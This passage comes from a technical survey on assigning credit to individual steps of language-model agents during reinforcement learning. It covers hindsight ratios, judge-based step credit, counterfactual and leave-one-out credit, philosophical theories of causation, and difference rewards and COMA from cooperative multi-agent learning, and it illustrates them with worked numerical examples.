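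AgentBrew raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over the three applications from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 12.3% for training only on runs that a judge had approved. On Notion, AgentBrew reached 14.2%, and weighting every action equally reached 10.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 tasks, so the difference would be a single task. The average score, which gives partial credit, is stronger evidence, at 70.1 for AgentBrew and 61.6 for equal weighting. Scoring about 8,500 runs took roughly nine hours on four H100 processors.

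### Hindsight ratios

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed looking backwards from the outcome. Their method compares how often the agent takes an action in some situation with how often it turns out to have taken that action in the runs that led to a particular outcome. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two equals the factor by which the action changes the chance of the outcome:

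$$\frac{h(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}$$

Here $u$ is the outcome, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $h(a \mid s, u)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$ given that $u$ followed. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference.

Suppose the agent starts by filtering the table in half of its runs, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does and 30% when it doesn't. Out of 100 runs, 55 succeed, and 40 of those began with the filter. So $h$ is 40/55, or about 0.73, and the ratio is (40/55)/0.5, or about 1.45. Dividing the success rate with filtering by the overall success rate, 0.8/0.55, gives the same number. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by the overall success rate gives 0.25, which is the advantage of filtering. P doesn't change the chance of success, so its ratio is 1 and its credit is zero.

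These answers are right for both steps, even though nobody reran anything. The exact ratio is a sound causal estimate because the agent chooses at random between its options in a given situation, so no hidden factor can make both the filtering and the success more likely.

Nobody has the exact ratio for a language-model agent. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that the identity requires exact conditional probabilities and a policy that gives the relevant actions nonzero probability. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an extra model to predict the action from the outcome, which is practical when the list of possible actions is short. But a text action could be almost anything, and *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies estimating $h$ as the main practical difficulty.

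### Which outcome to look back from

The result also depends on what counts as the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues considered both the total reward and particular future states. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) showed that crediting actions for reaching future states can produce spurious contributions, because a detailed state contains traces of earlier actions whether or not those actions mattered.

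Suppose the agent prints a sentence like P's in half of its runs. If the outcome is a final transcript containing that sentence, the agent certainly printed it, so $h$ is 1, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and P looks important. If the outcome is success instead, $h$ is 0.5 because half of the successful runs contain the sentence, and the ratio is 1.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that crediting actions for progress towards states gives the same estimate as REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so the extra work has no benefit. Language agents are an extreme case if the state is the full transcript, because the transcript records every action.

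Their remedy, COCOA, measures contributions to the reward itself, or to a description of whatever produced the reward:

$$w(s, a, u) = \frac{p(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

They prove that this gives an unbiased gradient if $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward and the coefficients are exact. In a simplified setting with one decision to optimise and one final reward, using the reward alone as $u$ gives the least noise in this family of estimators. In their experiments, an agent had to pick up a key long before it reached the door the key opened. COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while the earlier hindsight method and standard baselines got worse. These agents had only a few actions to choose from, so the results don't show how to estimate the coefficients for text.

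### Asking the agent's own model

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate $h$ by prompting. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful final state into the agent's prompt and measures how probable each recorded action becomes, averaging over tokens so that long actions don't automatically score lower. It then divides each score by the mean score in the run:

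$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

HCAPO clips extreme values and multiplies each step's discounted reward by $\rho_t$. Tan and colleagues call this weight a "causal filter".

The denominator is the weak point. In theory, it should be the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues correctly note that averaging over all possible outcomes would give this probability, but they instead average over the different actions in one run, all scored with the same outcome. Routine actions score highly because they are easy to predict even without knowing the outcome.

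Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, restore the missing comparison. They score each action with and without the outcome in the prompt, take the ratio, divide by the run's mean ratio, and clip the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. With some invented scores for the order-value run, the two methods rank the steps in opposite orders:

| Step | Score without outcome | Score with outcome | HCAPO weight before clipping | RELACE weight |
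|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

HCAPO favours P because the model expected it all along. RELACE favours F because knowing the outcome changed its score the most.

RELACE's score only roughly approximates the exact ratio because its prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the final observation. The score therefore reflects the model's assessment of how sensible an action is given that goal, which may differ from how often the agent took the action in runs that ended there. If the final screen still showed P's sentence, printing it would seem a sensible way to reach that screen, which is the kind of spurious contribution that Meulemans and colleagues warned about. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge this, describing their weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal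 contribution".

Both methods multiply the weight by the reward, so in a failed run with zero reward, a good filtering step and the mistake that followed it both score zero. Both methods also discard negative corrections in successful runs, so P would keep at least the +1.73 that GRPO gave it.

Scoring takes only about 8% of training time for either method, because the model only reads existing actions. Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. The average WebShop run also shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. The researchers also found fewer "redundant" actions as training went on, but they defined an action as redundant if its hindsight score was low, so this doesn't independently show that the scores were right.

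HCAPO's advantage over GRPO depends on which GRPO results it is compared with. Tan and colleagues took theirs from the GiGPO paper. Chakrabarti and Indurthi used newer published figures for the same 7-billion-parameter model, in which GRPO reaches 83.3% on ALFWorld and 75.0% on WebShop. Against those figures, HCAPO's advantage shrinks to 8 points on ALFWorld and disappears on WebShop.

RELACE did better still, scoring 97.7% on ALFWorld and 82.3% on WebShop with that model. Like GiGPO, it also compares actions that different attempts took in similar states, and GiGPO alone scored 94.3% and 78.4%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GiGPO scored 73.8%, RELACE without the original-context score reached 75.8%, and the full method reached 79.4%. That ordering supports the corrected ratio, although the full method's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

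Some of RELACE's gains over GiGPO may also come from its discount, which more strongly favors finishing quickly. RELACE multiplies the reward by 0.6 for every step between the action and the end of the run, while the GiGPO baseline used 0.95. One extra step therefore cuts RELACE's return by 40%, which is more than the largest possible difference between two of its hindsight weights.

### Judges that name the responsible steps

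A judge, a language model prompted to assess the run, can use more information than a likelihood score does. It can read F's command, connect it to the question about 2025, and explain why the filter was necessary even though it printed nothing.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge both to replace the outcome reward and to divide it among steps. For each task, GPT-5.4 writes a list of criteria based on the instruction and the agent's attempts. It then marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion that applies and cites the steps responsible. DRACO keeps only the criteria that at least one attempt failed. An attempt's reward is its passes minus its failures, divided by its passes plus its failures, and GRPO converts this into a score $A$ for the attempt.

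DRACO then distributes $A$ over the steps:

1. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of the criteria citing it that passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps.
2. The step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is positive or zero, and $1 - Q_j$ if $A$ is negative.
3. Each token in the step receives

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all the steps. Dividing by $n_j$ means that a step can't gain total credit by being longer, and the total over the run is the same as under GRPO.

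This works well on the failed order-value attempt. The judge would cite the filtering step for the passed criterion about the year, and the step that took the mean for the failed criterion about the median. When $A$ is negative, the filtering step gets a weight of 0, so it isn't penalized.

Assigning credit is harder in the successful run. If every criterion passes, F and C both have a quality of 1, and P inherits the average, also 1, so all three steps receive the same total credit. P would lose credit only if the judge wrote a criterion against redundant output and marked it as failed.

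The judge's citations are opinions about what mattered, and DRACO doesn't check them by changing a step. A later section covers tests that compare such opinions and hindsight scores with the effects of real interventions.

Training with the judge raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate on AppWorld's standard test set from 69.4% to 85.3%, compared with 80.0% for GRPO trained on the benchmark's own pass-or-fail tests. Most of the gain came from the criteria, since the same method without step credit reached 82.1%. Step credit added 3.2 points on the standard set and 2.2 on the harder test set. With one fixed list of criteria for all tasks, step credit raised the success rate by 0.8 points on the standard set and lowered it by 1.1 on the harder one. Gandhi and colleagues think that general criteria give the judge too little to connect with particular steps. They did not measure how much results vary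 between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. They acknowledge that better final performance doesn't prove that the credit went to the right steps.

Using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. Letting the agent's own model judge its attempts cut this to $316, but success on the standard set fell to 81.1%. Gandhi and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with those of a simpler version of the self-judge. This simpler version passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed.

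Weaker judges have done worse in other studies. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with a judge of the same size that rated each search for correctness, efficiency and clarity. The agent scored 28.2%, compared with 28.5% for GRPO without a judge. When Lyu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate its own actions on Notion, accuracy was 7.1%, below the 10.7% from treating every action equally.

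## What a counterfactual credit measures

Counterfactual credit replaces a judge's opinion of a step with a comparison. It is the expected outcome after the agent's actual step minus the expected outcome after an alternative, from the same situation and with the same agent finishing the task:

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t, \mu] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a', \mu], \qquad a' \sim q$$

As before, $R$ is the reward, $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the action. The *alternative action* $a'$ comes from a distribution $q$, which may put all its probability on one action. The *continuation policy* $\mu$ is the fixed version of the agent that finishes the task in both branches.

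Zhang points out that different choices of $q$ and $\mu$ define different quantities. Different time limits and scoring methods do too. Two papers can therefore report different causal credits for the same step without either being wrong.

### What replaces the step

The table below shows how F's credit depends on the change. The first three rows follow the hindsight example. In half of its runs, the agent starts by filtering, and it succeeds in 80% of those runs and 30% of the others. In these rows, the agent carries on freely after the change. The last two rows change the finished run instead, so the agent only has to write its answer. The 0.6 and 0.75 are new invented numbers.

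| Change to step F | Success with F | Success after the change | F's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a fresh action from the agent's policy | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Take a default action, such as printing ten rows | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Run F, but edit its output to report an error | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Delete F and execute the later steps again | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Delete F from the transcript only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

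When the counterfactual replaces a step with a fresh draw from the policy, the step's credit is its advantage, so steps the agent takes habitually get almost no credit. If the agent filtered in 99% of its runs, F's credit would fall to 0.005, even though the answer would depend on the filter just as much. This low credit makes sense for training, because the agent has almost nothing left to learn about filtering, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the run succeeded.

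An agent's habits also make the advantage hard to measure, because the agent rarely takes the alternatives. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search a codebase for the files that need changing. They resumed runs several times from each of 10 decision points, and at half of these points the agent chose the same kind of action every time. In such cases, their method substitutes another action and executes it.

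F gets slightly less credit when compared with the table's default action than with a fresh draw, because the agent often filters after seeing orders from several years in the ten printed rows. A different default, such as submitting an answer immediately, would give F much more credit.

Editing the tool's output tests something else. The table is still filtered, but the agent sees an error message and often filters again, which does no harm. The credit of 0.05 therefore measures how much the agent relies on the message. He and colleagues never fabricate tool outputs because doing so changes what the agent observed instead of what it did.

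The credit we measure by deleting F also depends on whether we rerun C. If C runs again without F, it takes the median over all the years and usually gets the wrong number. If we only cut F from the transcript, the "41.80" that C printed remains and the agent copies it into its answer, so F appears to have had no effect.

Li and colleagues use a small grid game to show how much the credit depends on the alternative. The player has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 moves. When the alternative is a random move, the moves get similar credit because each has to be right, though the credit tapers off once the door is open, since a random player might then stumble onto the goal. When the alternative is a player that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the moves after the door get almost no credit, because that player would have made them anyway. The credit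 goes to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that this player would have got wrong.

The continuation policy matters for similar reasons. A stronger agent might notice the orders from other years and filter them out later, so F would make less difference. Whichever agent finishes the task, it must run under the same conditions in both branches. He et al. require even the prompt for resuming the task to be identical byte for byte, because any difference would be a second change. They also distinguish their measure from experiments that remove a step and restart the whole run. Those experiments discard the history that led to the step, so they show whether that kind of step helps in general.

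### The action and the tool's reply

A step includes what the tool returned, and the agent controls only part of that. He and colleagues separate the two. Let $h$ be everything that happened before the step and $o_t$ the tool's reply. The change in the expected outcome over the whole step is then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a_t, o_t] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a_t]\big)$$

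The left-hand bracket is the advantage of the action. The right-hand bracket is the contribution of the reply.

Suppose a research agent has a 40% chance of success. It decides on a search that raises its chance to 50%, and unusually good results then raise it to 80%. The step gained 0.4 in total, of which 0.1 came from the decision and 0.3 from the results. The results' contribution averages zero over everything the search might have returned, so including it adds noise to training without favouring any action. It can still be useful to developers. He et al. note that a weak action calls for better planning, while weak results call for better tools or indexing.

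The size of a tool's reply is a poor guide to its effect. As He and colleagues point out, a text search that finds nothing can make an agent abandon a directory, which may determine the run's outcome. F's empty output is a similar case. Reading a long file, by contrast, can add thousands of words to the transcript without changing any later action.

### On average, or in this run

Filtering raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, an average gain of 0.5. This is an *interventional* effect, which measures what tends to happen if the step changes. It doesn't determine whether a particular successful run would have failed without the filter. That question is *counterfactual* in the strict sense, because asking about one run means keeping its chance events the same, both the random draws used to sample the model's later actions and any randomness in the tools.

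To see why the strict question is harder, imagine that all the later luck comes down to one random number between 0 and 1. A filtered run succeeds if the number is below 0.8. There are many ways for the same luck to affect an unfiltered run, and here are two:

- An unfiltered run succeeds if the number is below 0.3. The filter then made the difference in 62.5% of the successful filtered runs and never did any harm.
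- An unfiltered run succeeds if the number is above 0.7. The filter then made the difference in 87.5% of the successful filtered runs, and every filtered run that failed would have succeeded without it.

Both versions give success rates of 0.8 and 0.3 and an average effect of 0.5. You could not distinguish them with any number of ordinary reruns, because each rerun samples the randomness again.

Researchers therefore have to decide how luck carries over to a run that never happened. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) study search agents whose search tool and grader are deterministic, so all the luck comes from the model's sampling. They change one turn and reuse the recorded random numbers at later turns, even if the text has changed. Li and colleagues reuse recorded luck only while the altered run matches the original in both situation and action, and draw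 new luck after that. According to He and colleagues, the original run constrains the altered one less and less as the two diverge, so over a long run the strict question gradually turns into the interventional one.

Whether the two branches share the same randomness matters less for training than for explanation. Surio and colleagues prove that their credit equals the advantage on average, however closely the randomness matches. Sharing it makes the estimate less noisy, so fewer replays are needed for the same precision.

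### When the credit can be measured

Suppose we rerun a trajectory from just before a step, with the full situation restored, and can validly execute both the actual action and the alternative there. According to Zhang, if both branches then use the same continuation policy, time limit and scoring, the average difference between their outcomes is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_t$. Sharing random numbers between the branches can change how noisy the estimate is, but doesn't bias it.

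The environment has to be restored along with the text of the conversation. Suppose F overwrites the table in memory. If we show the agent the transcript from before F but leave the filtered table in place, the branch "without" F will succeed just as often, and F will seem useless. Zhang distinguishes between feeding the text back to the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment. A simple check is to run the same branch several times and see how much the outcome varies. He and colleagues tested their environment by executing 100 actions three more times each, and the outputs always matched.

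Without restoration, the data may not even reveal whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip. To make the example concrete, suppose an agent can read either a live database or a cached copy. The coin determines which of them works, and the agent sees a status message about it that the log leaves out. The agent always picks a source that works, so every run earns a reward of 1. Here are two possible worlds that would produce exactly this log:

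| Coin | Source the agent reads | Reward in the log | World A: live / cached | World B: live / cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Live | 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Tails | Cached | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The last two columns give the rewards each source would have produced. In world A, the live database always works and the cached copy works half the time, so reading the live database is better by 0.5 on average, while in world B it is worse by 0.5. The log is the same in both worlds: half the runs read the live database, half read the cached copy, and all of them succeed. More runs or a better judge wouldn't help, because neither would show what would have happened if a run had used the other source.

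Logs can still support causal conclusions if they contain everything the agent saw, as He and colleagues prove for replayable environments. Two runs with the same history then differ in their next action only by chance, which is also why the exact hindsight ratio was sound. In the coin example, the status message breaks this condition. The condition can also fail when an agent's software condenses a long history and the log misses something that influenced the next action.

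Finding enough runs with the same history is hard in practice because long transcripts rarely repeat, and some of those runs must also include the alternative step. The most direct methods therefore restore a situation and run the agent again.

Zhang sorts causal claims into four tiers of evidence: reruns from a restored state, logs that meet the necessary conditions, simulations by a model, and predictions that stand in for causal effects. Unchecked judges and critics belong in the last tier.

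### Four criteria for causal credit

Li and colleagues' minimum requirement, that causes get some credit and other steps none, makes up the first two of their four criteria:

- *Admissibility*: a step that had no effect on the outcome gets zero credit.
- *Power*: a step that did affect the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative.
- *Normality*: a step gets more credit when the alternatives it improves on are more likely.
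- *Effect scaling*: against the same alternatives, a step with a larger effect gets more credit.

In the order-value run, a credit measure is admissible only if it gives P zero credit, and it has power only if it gives both F and C nonzero credit. Word overlap with the answer meets neither requirement.

The advantage behaves as it should for both normality and effect scaling. Normality concerns what the agent would otherwise have done. If the agent filtered in only 10% of its runs instead of half, F's advantage would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, because F would replace a mistake the agent usually makes. For effect scaling, suppose the agent again filters in half its runs but succeeds in only 10% of its unfiltered runs instead of 30%. F's advantage would then rise from 0.25 to 0.35.

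It can fail the power criterion, though. In Li and colleagues' two-branch game from the first section, a player who moves at random wins half the time on either the skill branch or the coin-flip branch, so the advantage of the first move is zero. Yet the move matters in individual runs. Choosing the skill branch replaces a coin flip with a certain win if the player then makes the winning last move, or with a certain loss if the player makes the losing one, and these effects cancel on average.

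Li and colleagues state that their own Shapley-value credit meets all four criteria, but they overlook the same problem in their proof of power. They show that a weighted average contains a nonzero term and conclude that the average is nonzero. The terms could still cancel if a step helps in some combinations of steps and hurts in others.

### Two steps that are each enough

Philosophers have studied similar problems, and Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave the best-known counterfactual theory of causation. As Baltimore (2011) summarizes it, one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and a cause is linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences.

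This is close to what leave-one-out credit measures, and both have trouble with *overdetermination*, in which two events are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose that after C computes the median, the agent also runs a database query, D, which prints the same number. The number still appears if we remove only C or only D, so each gets zero credit. Each zero is correct for removing that step alone, but a developer who deleted every step with zero credit would remove both, and the chance of success would drop from 0.9 to 0.2.

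The opposite error occurs when steps are more effective together than separately. In the original run, removing F lowers the chance of success by 0.6 and removing C lowers it by 0.7, a total of 1.3. Together they raised the chance of success by only 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9. Leave-one-out credit counts their joint contribution twice. Shapley values address both problems by averaging over the orders in which the steps could be added.

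Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate overdetermination with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Either match alone would burn it down. They test whether the outcome depends on an event under some *contingency*, meaning a hypothetical change to other events. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause, and by the same argument so is the second. In the agent's run, C is a cause because the answer would have depended on it if D had been absent.

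Halpern later proposed a stricter definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts. Under it, we can hold other events fixed only as they actually were, so we can't assume that D was absent. Neither C nor D is therefore a cause by itself, but the two together are.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. An event's *degree of responsibility* is

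$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. Something that isn't a cause has a responsibility of zero. If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because a single switch would have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. C and D would each get 1/2, since removing one makes the other necessary.

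These numbers can't directly divide up a reward because their total varies. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a total responsibility of 6, while the eleven voters in the 11–0 election have a total of about 1.8. The scale also depends on how many events would have to change, but not on how likely those changes are. It can show that C and D were redundant, but a training method would still need a rule for turning that into credit.

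### A backup that would have stepped in

*Preemption* is a different kind of redundancy, in which one event produces the outcome and prevents a backup from doing so. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires approaching a house, where fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. The house would have burned without fire A, but most people would still call fire A the cause. Lewis's original theory did not handle such cases well, and he later proposed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls "a fairly radical revision". Andreas and Guenther (2022) offer a different definition of causation, which they argue handles more cases than any test using contingencies.

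Suppose the software around the order-value agent checks each answer before accepting it, and sends the agent back to filter if it skipped that step. Runs without F then succeed as often as runs with it, so F's counterfactual credit is zero, even though F did the filtering in this run.

For training, a credit of zero is reasonable because encouraging F would not make success more likely. It might save a few turns, but the outcome reward does not depend on the number of turns. The credit is only valid while the check is in place, though. A developer could later remove the check, and the agent may have had little reason to learn to filter on its own.

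A credit of zero is wrong for explaining the run, and finding the right value requires more detail about what happened. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only the two throws and the broken bottle treats the throws alike, as if the rocks had hit together. A model that also records whether each rock hit the bottle distinguishes them. Billy's rock would have hit only if Suzy's had not, so Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's isn't. Billy's responsibility is therefore zero, while Suzy's is 1/2 because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

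### The first print and the reprint

P earned no credit in the original run because C had already printed the number. A print can matter if the number is not yet visible. Suppose that, after F, the agent takes three steps:

- Step S computes the median and stores it without printing anything.
- Step P1 prints "41.80".
- Step P2 prints it again.

The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has seen the number and 0.2 if it hasn't. The table compares three ways of scoring these steps. Responsibility requires a definite outcome, so for that score we treat success as certain if the agent has seen the number and impossible if it hasn't.

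| Step | Remove it from the finished run | Compare with answering immediately | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (stores the median) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| P1 (first print) | 0 | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| P2 (reprint) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures give S credit even though it printed nothing, whereas information gain would give it zero.

The measures give different results for P1. If we remove it from the finished run, P2 still prints the number, so P1 appears not to matter. If we instead go back to the point before P1 and have the agent answer immediately, it will probably fail because it hasn't seen the number. Before P2, it already has the number, so answering immediately doesn't lower its chance of success. The responsibility scores follow the same pattern as in the case of the thrown rocks, because P1 revealed the number and P2 would have done so only if P1 had not.

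P1's credit still depends on the alternative. If we replace P1 with an idle turn and the agent then reliably prints the number on the next turn, it succeeds just as often and P1's credit is zero.

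## Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines from cooperative multi-agent learning

Dividing one reward among the steps of a run resembles the older problem of dividing one reward among the members of a team. In cooperative multi-agent learning, several agents act at the same time and receive the same reward for their joint result. Each agent must learn from that reward which of its own actions were good, even though the reward also depends on what the other agents did.

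As the team grows, it gets harder for an agent to learn the effect of its own choice from the team's score. Suppose 100 agents each choose between two options, and the better option adds 1 to the score. If the other 99 agents choose at random, their choices give the score a standard deviation of about 5. An agent would need to try each option about 200 times before the effect of its own choice reached twice the standard error.

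### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for rewards that each agent could learn from easily and that would still lead the team to do well. One of their answers was the "wonderful life utility", which most researchers now call the *difference reward*. It is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action:

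$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward, $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is the default. In the example with 100 agents, the other 99 contribute the same amount to both terms, so their noise cancels and agent $i$ only has to try each option once.

An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward. Suppose agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others keep their actions. The subtracted term does not contain agent $i$'s action, so it is the same before and after the switch and drops out:

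$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The agent's reward and the team's reward therefore change by exactly the same amount, whatever the default action is.

This guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time. For example, two agents might earn 1 if both use an old file format, 2 if both use a new one, and nothing if their formats differ. If they start with the old format, neither gains by switching alone. Tumer and Wolpert make clear in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the plain team reward has the same weakness. The difference reward makes learning less noisy, but it doesn't help a team get out of this kind of situation.

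The reduction in noise can be large. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, reports an experiment in which 20 agents each placed one item in a bin, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 rounds, agents that learned from the difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, while agents that learned from the team's reward used 7.8.

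### Choosing the default action

The choice of default action affects how fast agents learn, though not the guarantee. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari also simulated 100 people who each chose three of four music formats, with everyone's total happiness as the team's reward. One version of the difference reward compared each person's choice with choosing no format, as an economist might when calculating a person's marginal contribution. Another compared it with choosing all four. The version with all four did far better, although no agent could have made either default choice.

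This is because subtracting $G(c_i, a_{-i})$ removes noise only if that term rises and falls with the team's actual reward. If the default is very unlike any action the agent takes, the other agents' actions may affect the two terms differently, leaving much of the noise.

Wolpert and Tumer's *aristocrat utility* avoids choosing a single default by averaging over the agent's possible actions:

$$AU_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} f(a')\, G(a', a_{-i})$$

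where $f$ is a probability distribution over those actions. The average doesn't depend on the action the agent actually took, so the alignment argument still works. Tumer and Wolpert argue that, under mild approximations, no other difference reward gives the agent a clearer signal.

The aristocrat utility was tested on a problem in which agents decide which of many inaccurate measuring devices to use, so that the devices' errors cancel out. With 1,000 devices, agents using the aristocrat utility got up to 20 times closer to zero error than a simple search did. It was also the only reward that let agents take full advantage of extra devices. With a fixed default, performance improved only about as fast as random choice did as devices were added.

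The natural choice for $f$ is the agent's own policy, but this causes a problem for agents that learn from a record of each action's past rewards. In the order-value example, filtering succeeds 80% of the time and not filtering 30%. If the agent filters half the time, the average success rate is 0.55, so the reward is 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25 for filtering and −0.25 for not filtering. Once the agent filters 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.75, and the rewards fall to 0.05 and −0.45. The two rewards differ by 0.5 under either policy, but an agent that compares a recent reward for filtering (0.05) with an old reward for not filtering (−0.25) would see a difference of only 0.3. According to Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, this circular dependence between the policy and the reward is why earlier researchers mostly used fixed defaults.

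### COMA's central critic

Foerster and colleagues avoided the problem with COMA, a method that uses the average as a baseline in a policy gradient. COMA also addressed the difficulty of computing a difference reward, which normally means simulating what would have happened under another action. The researchers wanted to train agents on battles in the video game StarCraft, which they couldn't easily rewind and replay.

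COMA learns a critic instead. During training, the critic sees the whole battlefield and every agent's action, while each agent sees only its own surroundings. The credit for agent $i$ is

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, a', a_{-i})$$

where $s$ is the full state of the game, $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done, and $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the team's future reward. The formula keeps the other agents' current actions fixed and averages over what agent $i$ might have done.

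The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns one value for each action available to agent $i$. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs, while a critic with one output for every combination of actions would need 100,000.

The subtracted average depends on the other agents' actions, but agent $i$ can't influence those because all agents act at the same time. Subtracting the average therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, for the same reason as with the baselines in the first section.

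The table shows the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs. The critics in the last three columns all saw the full state.

| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic of the state | Central critic, $Q - V$ | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

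The last two columns are the cleanest test of the counterfactual baseline, because both methods learn $Q$ centrally and differ mainly in what they subtract from it. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher, but on the mixed team it was still below the 63% achieved by a simple hand-written strategy.

COMA is now mostly of historical interest. Its critic must estimate the value of combinations of actions that the team may never have tried, and Foerster and colleagues expected central critics to become harder to train as teams grew. Later methods reduced what the critic has to estimate. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, uses a central critic that estimates only the value of the current situation, much like the central state critic in the table. QMIX learns a value for each agent and combines these into a team value, on the assumption that raising one agent's value never lowers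 the team's. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, argue that this assumption is hard to justify for language, since the same message can help in one context and harm in another.

A more basic problem is also that COMA's critic returns a separate value for every possible action, and a language-model agent's actions are messages, which are too numerous to list.

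### Removing one step at a time

The most direct way to apply difference rewards to a single agent is to treat each step as a member of the team and "no step" as its default. This gives the leave-one-out credit. In the order-value run, we keep the other commands as they were, execute them again, and let the agent write its answer:

| Step removed | Chance of success with all steps | Chance of success without it | Leave-one-out credit |
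|---|---|---|---|
| F (filters to 2025) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C (computes the median) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| P (prints the sentence) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

These credits correctly show that F is essential and P is useless. But as noted in the previous section, they add up to 1.3, while the steps together are worth only 0.8.

The extra 0.5 comes from the way F and C work together. On its own, F raises the chance of success by 0.1 and C raises it by 0.2. The remaining 0.5 of the 0.8 appears only when both are present. Removing either step loses all of this joint benefit, so both credits include it in full:

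- F's credit is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.
- C's credit is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

Under the difference reward, the credits need not add up to the team's reward, because each credit measures the effect of one step separately. This is a problem only if someone treats the credits as shares of the reward or rewards the agent for their sum. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, divide the joint benefit into shares that do add up to it.

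### When later steps react to earlier ones

Comparing steps to team members has an important limitation, because StarCraft agents choose their actions simultaneously, while a single agent chooses step C after seeing the result of step F. If we remove F and keep C fixed, C may no longer make sense.

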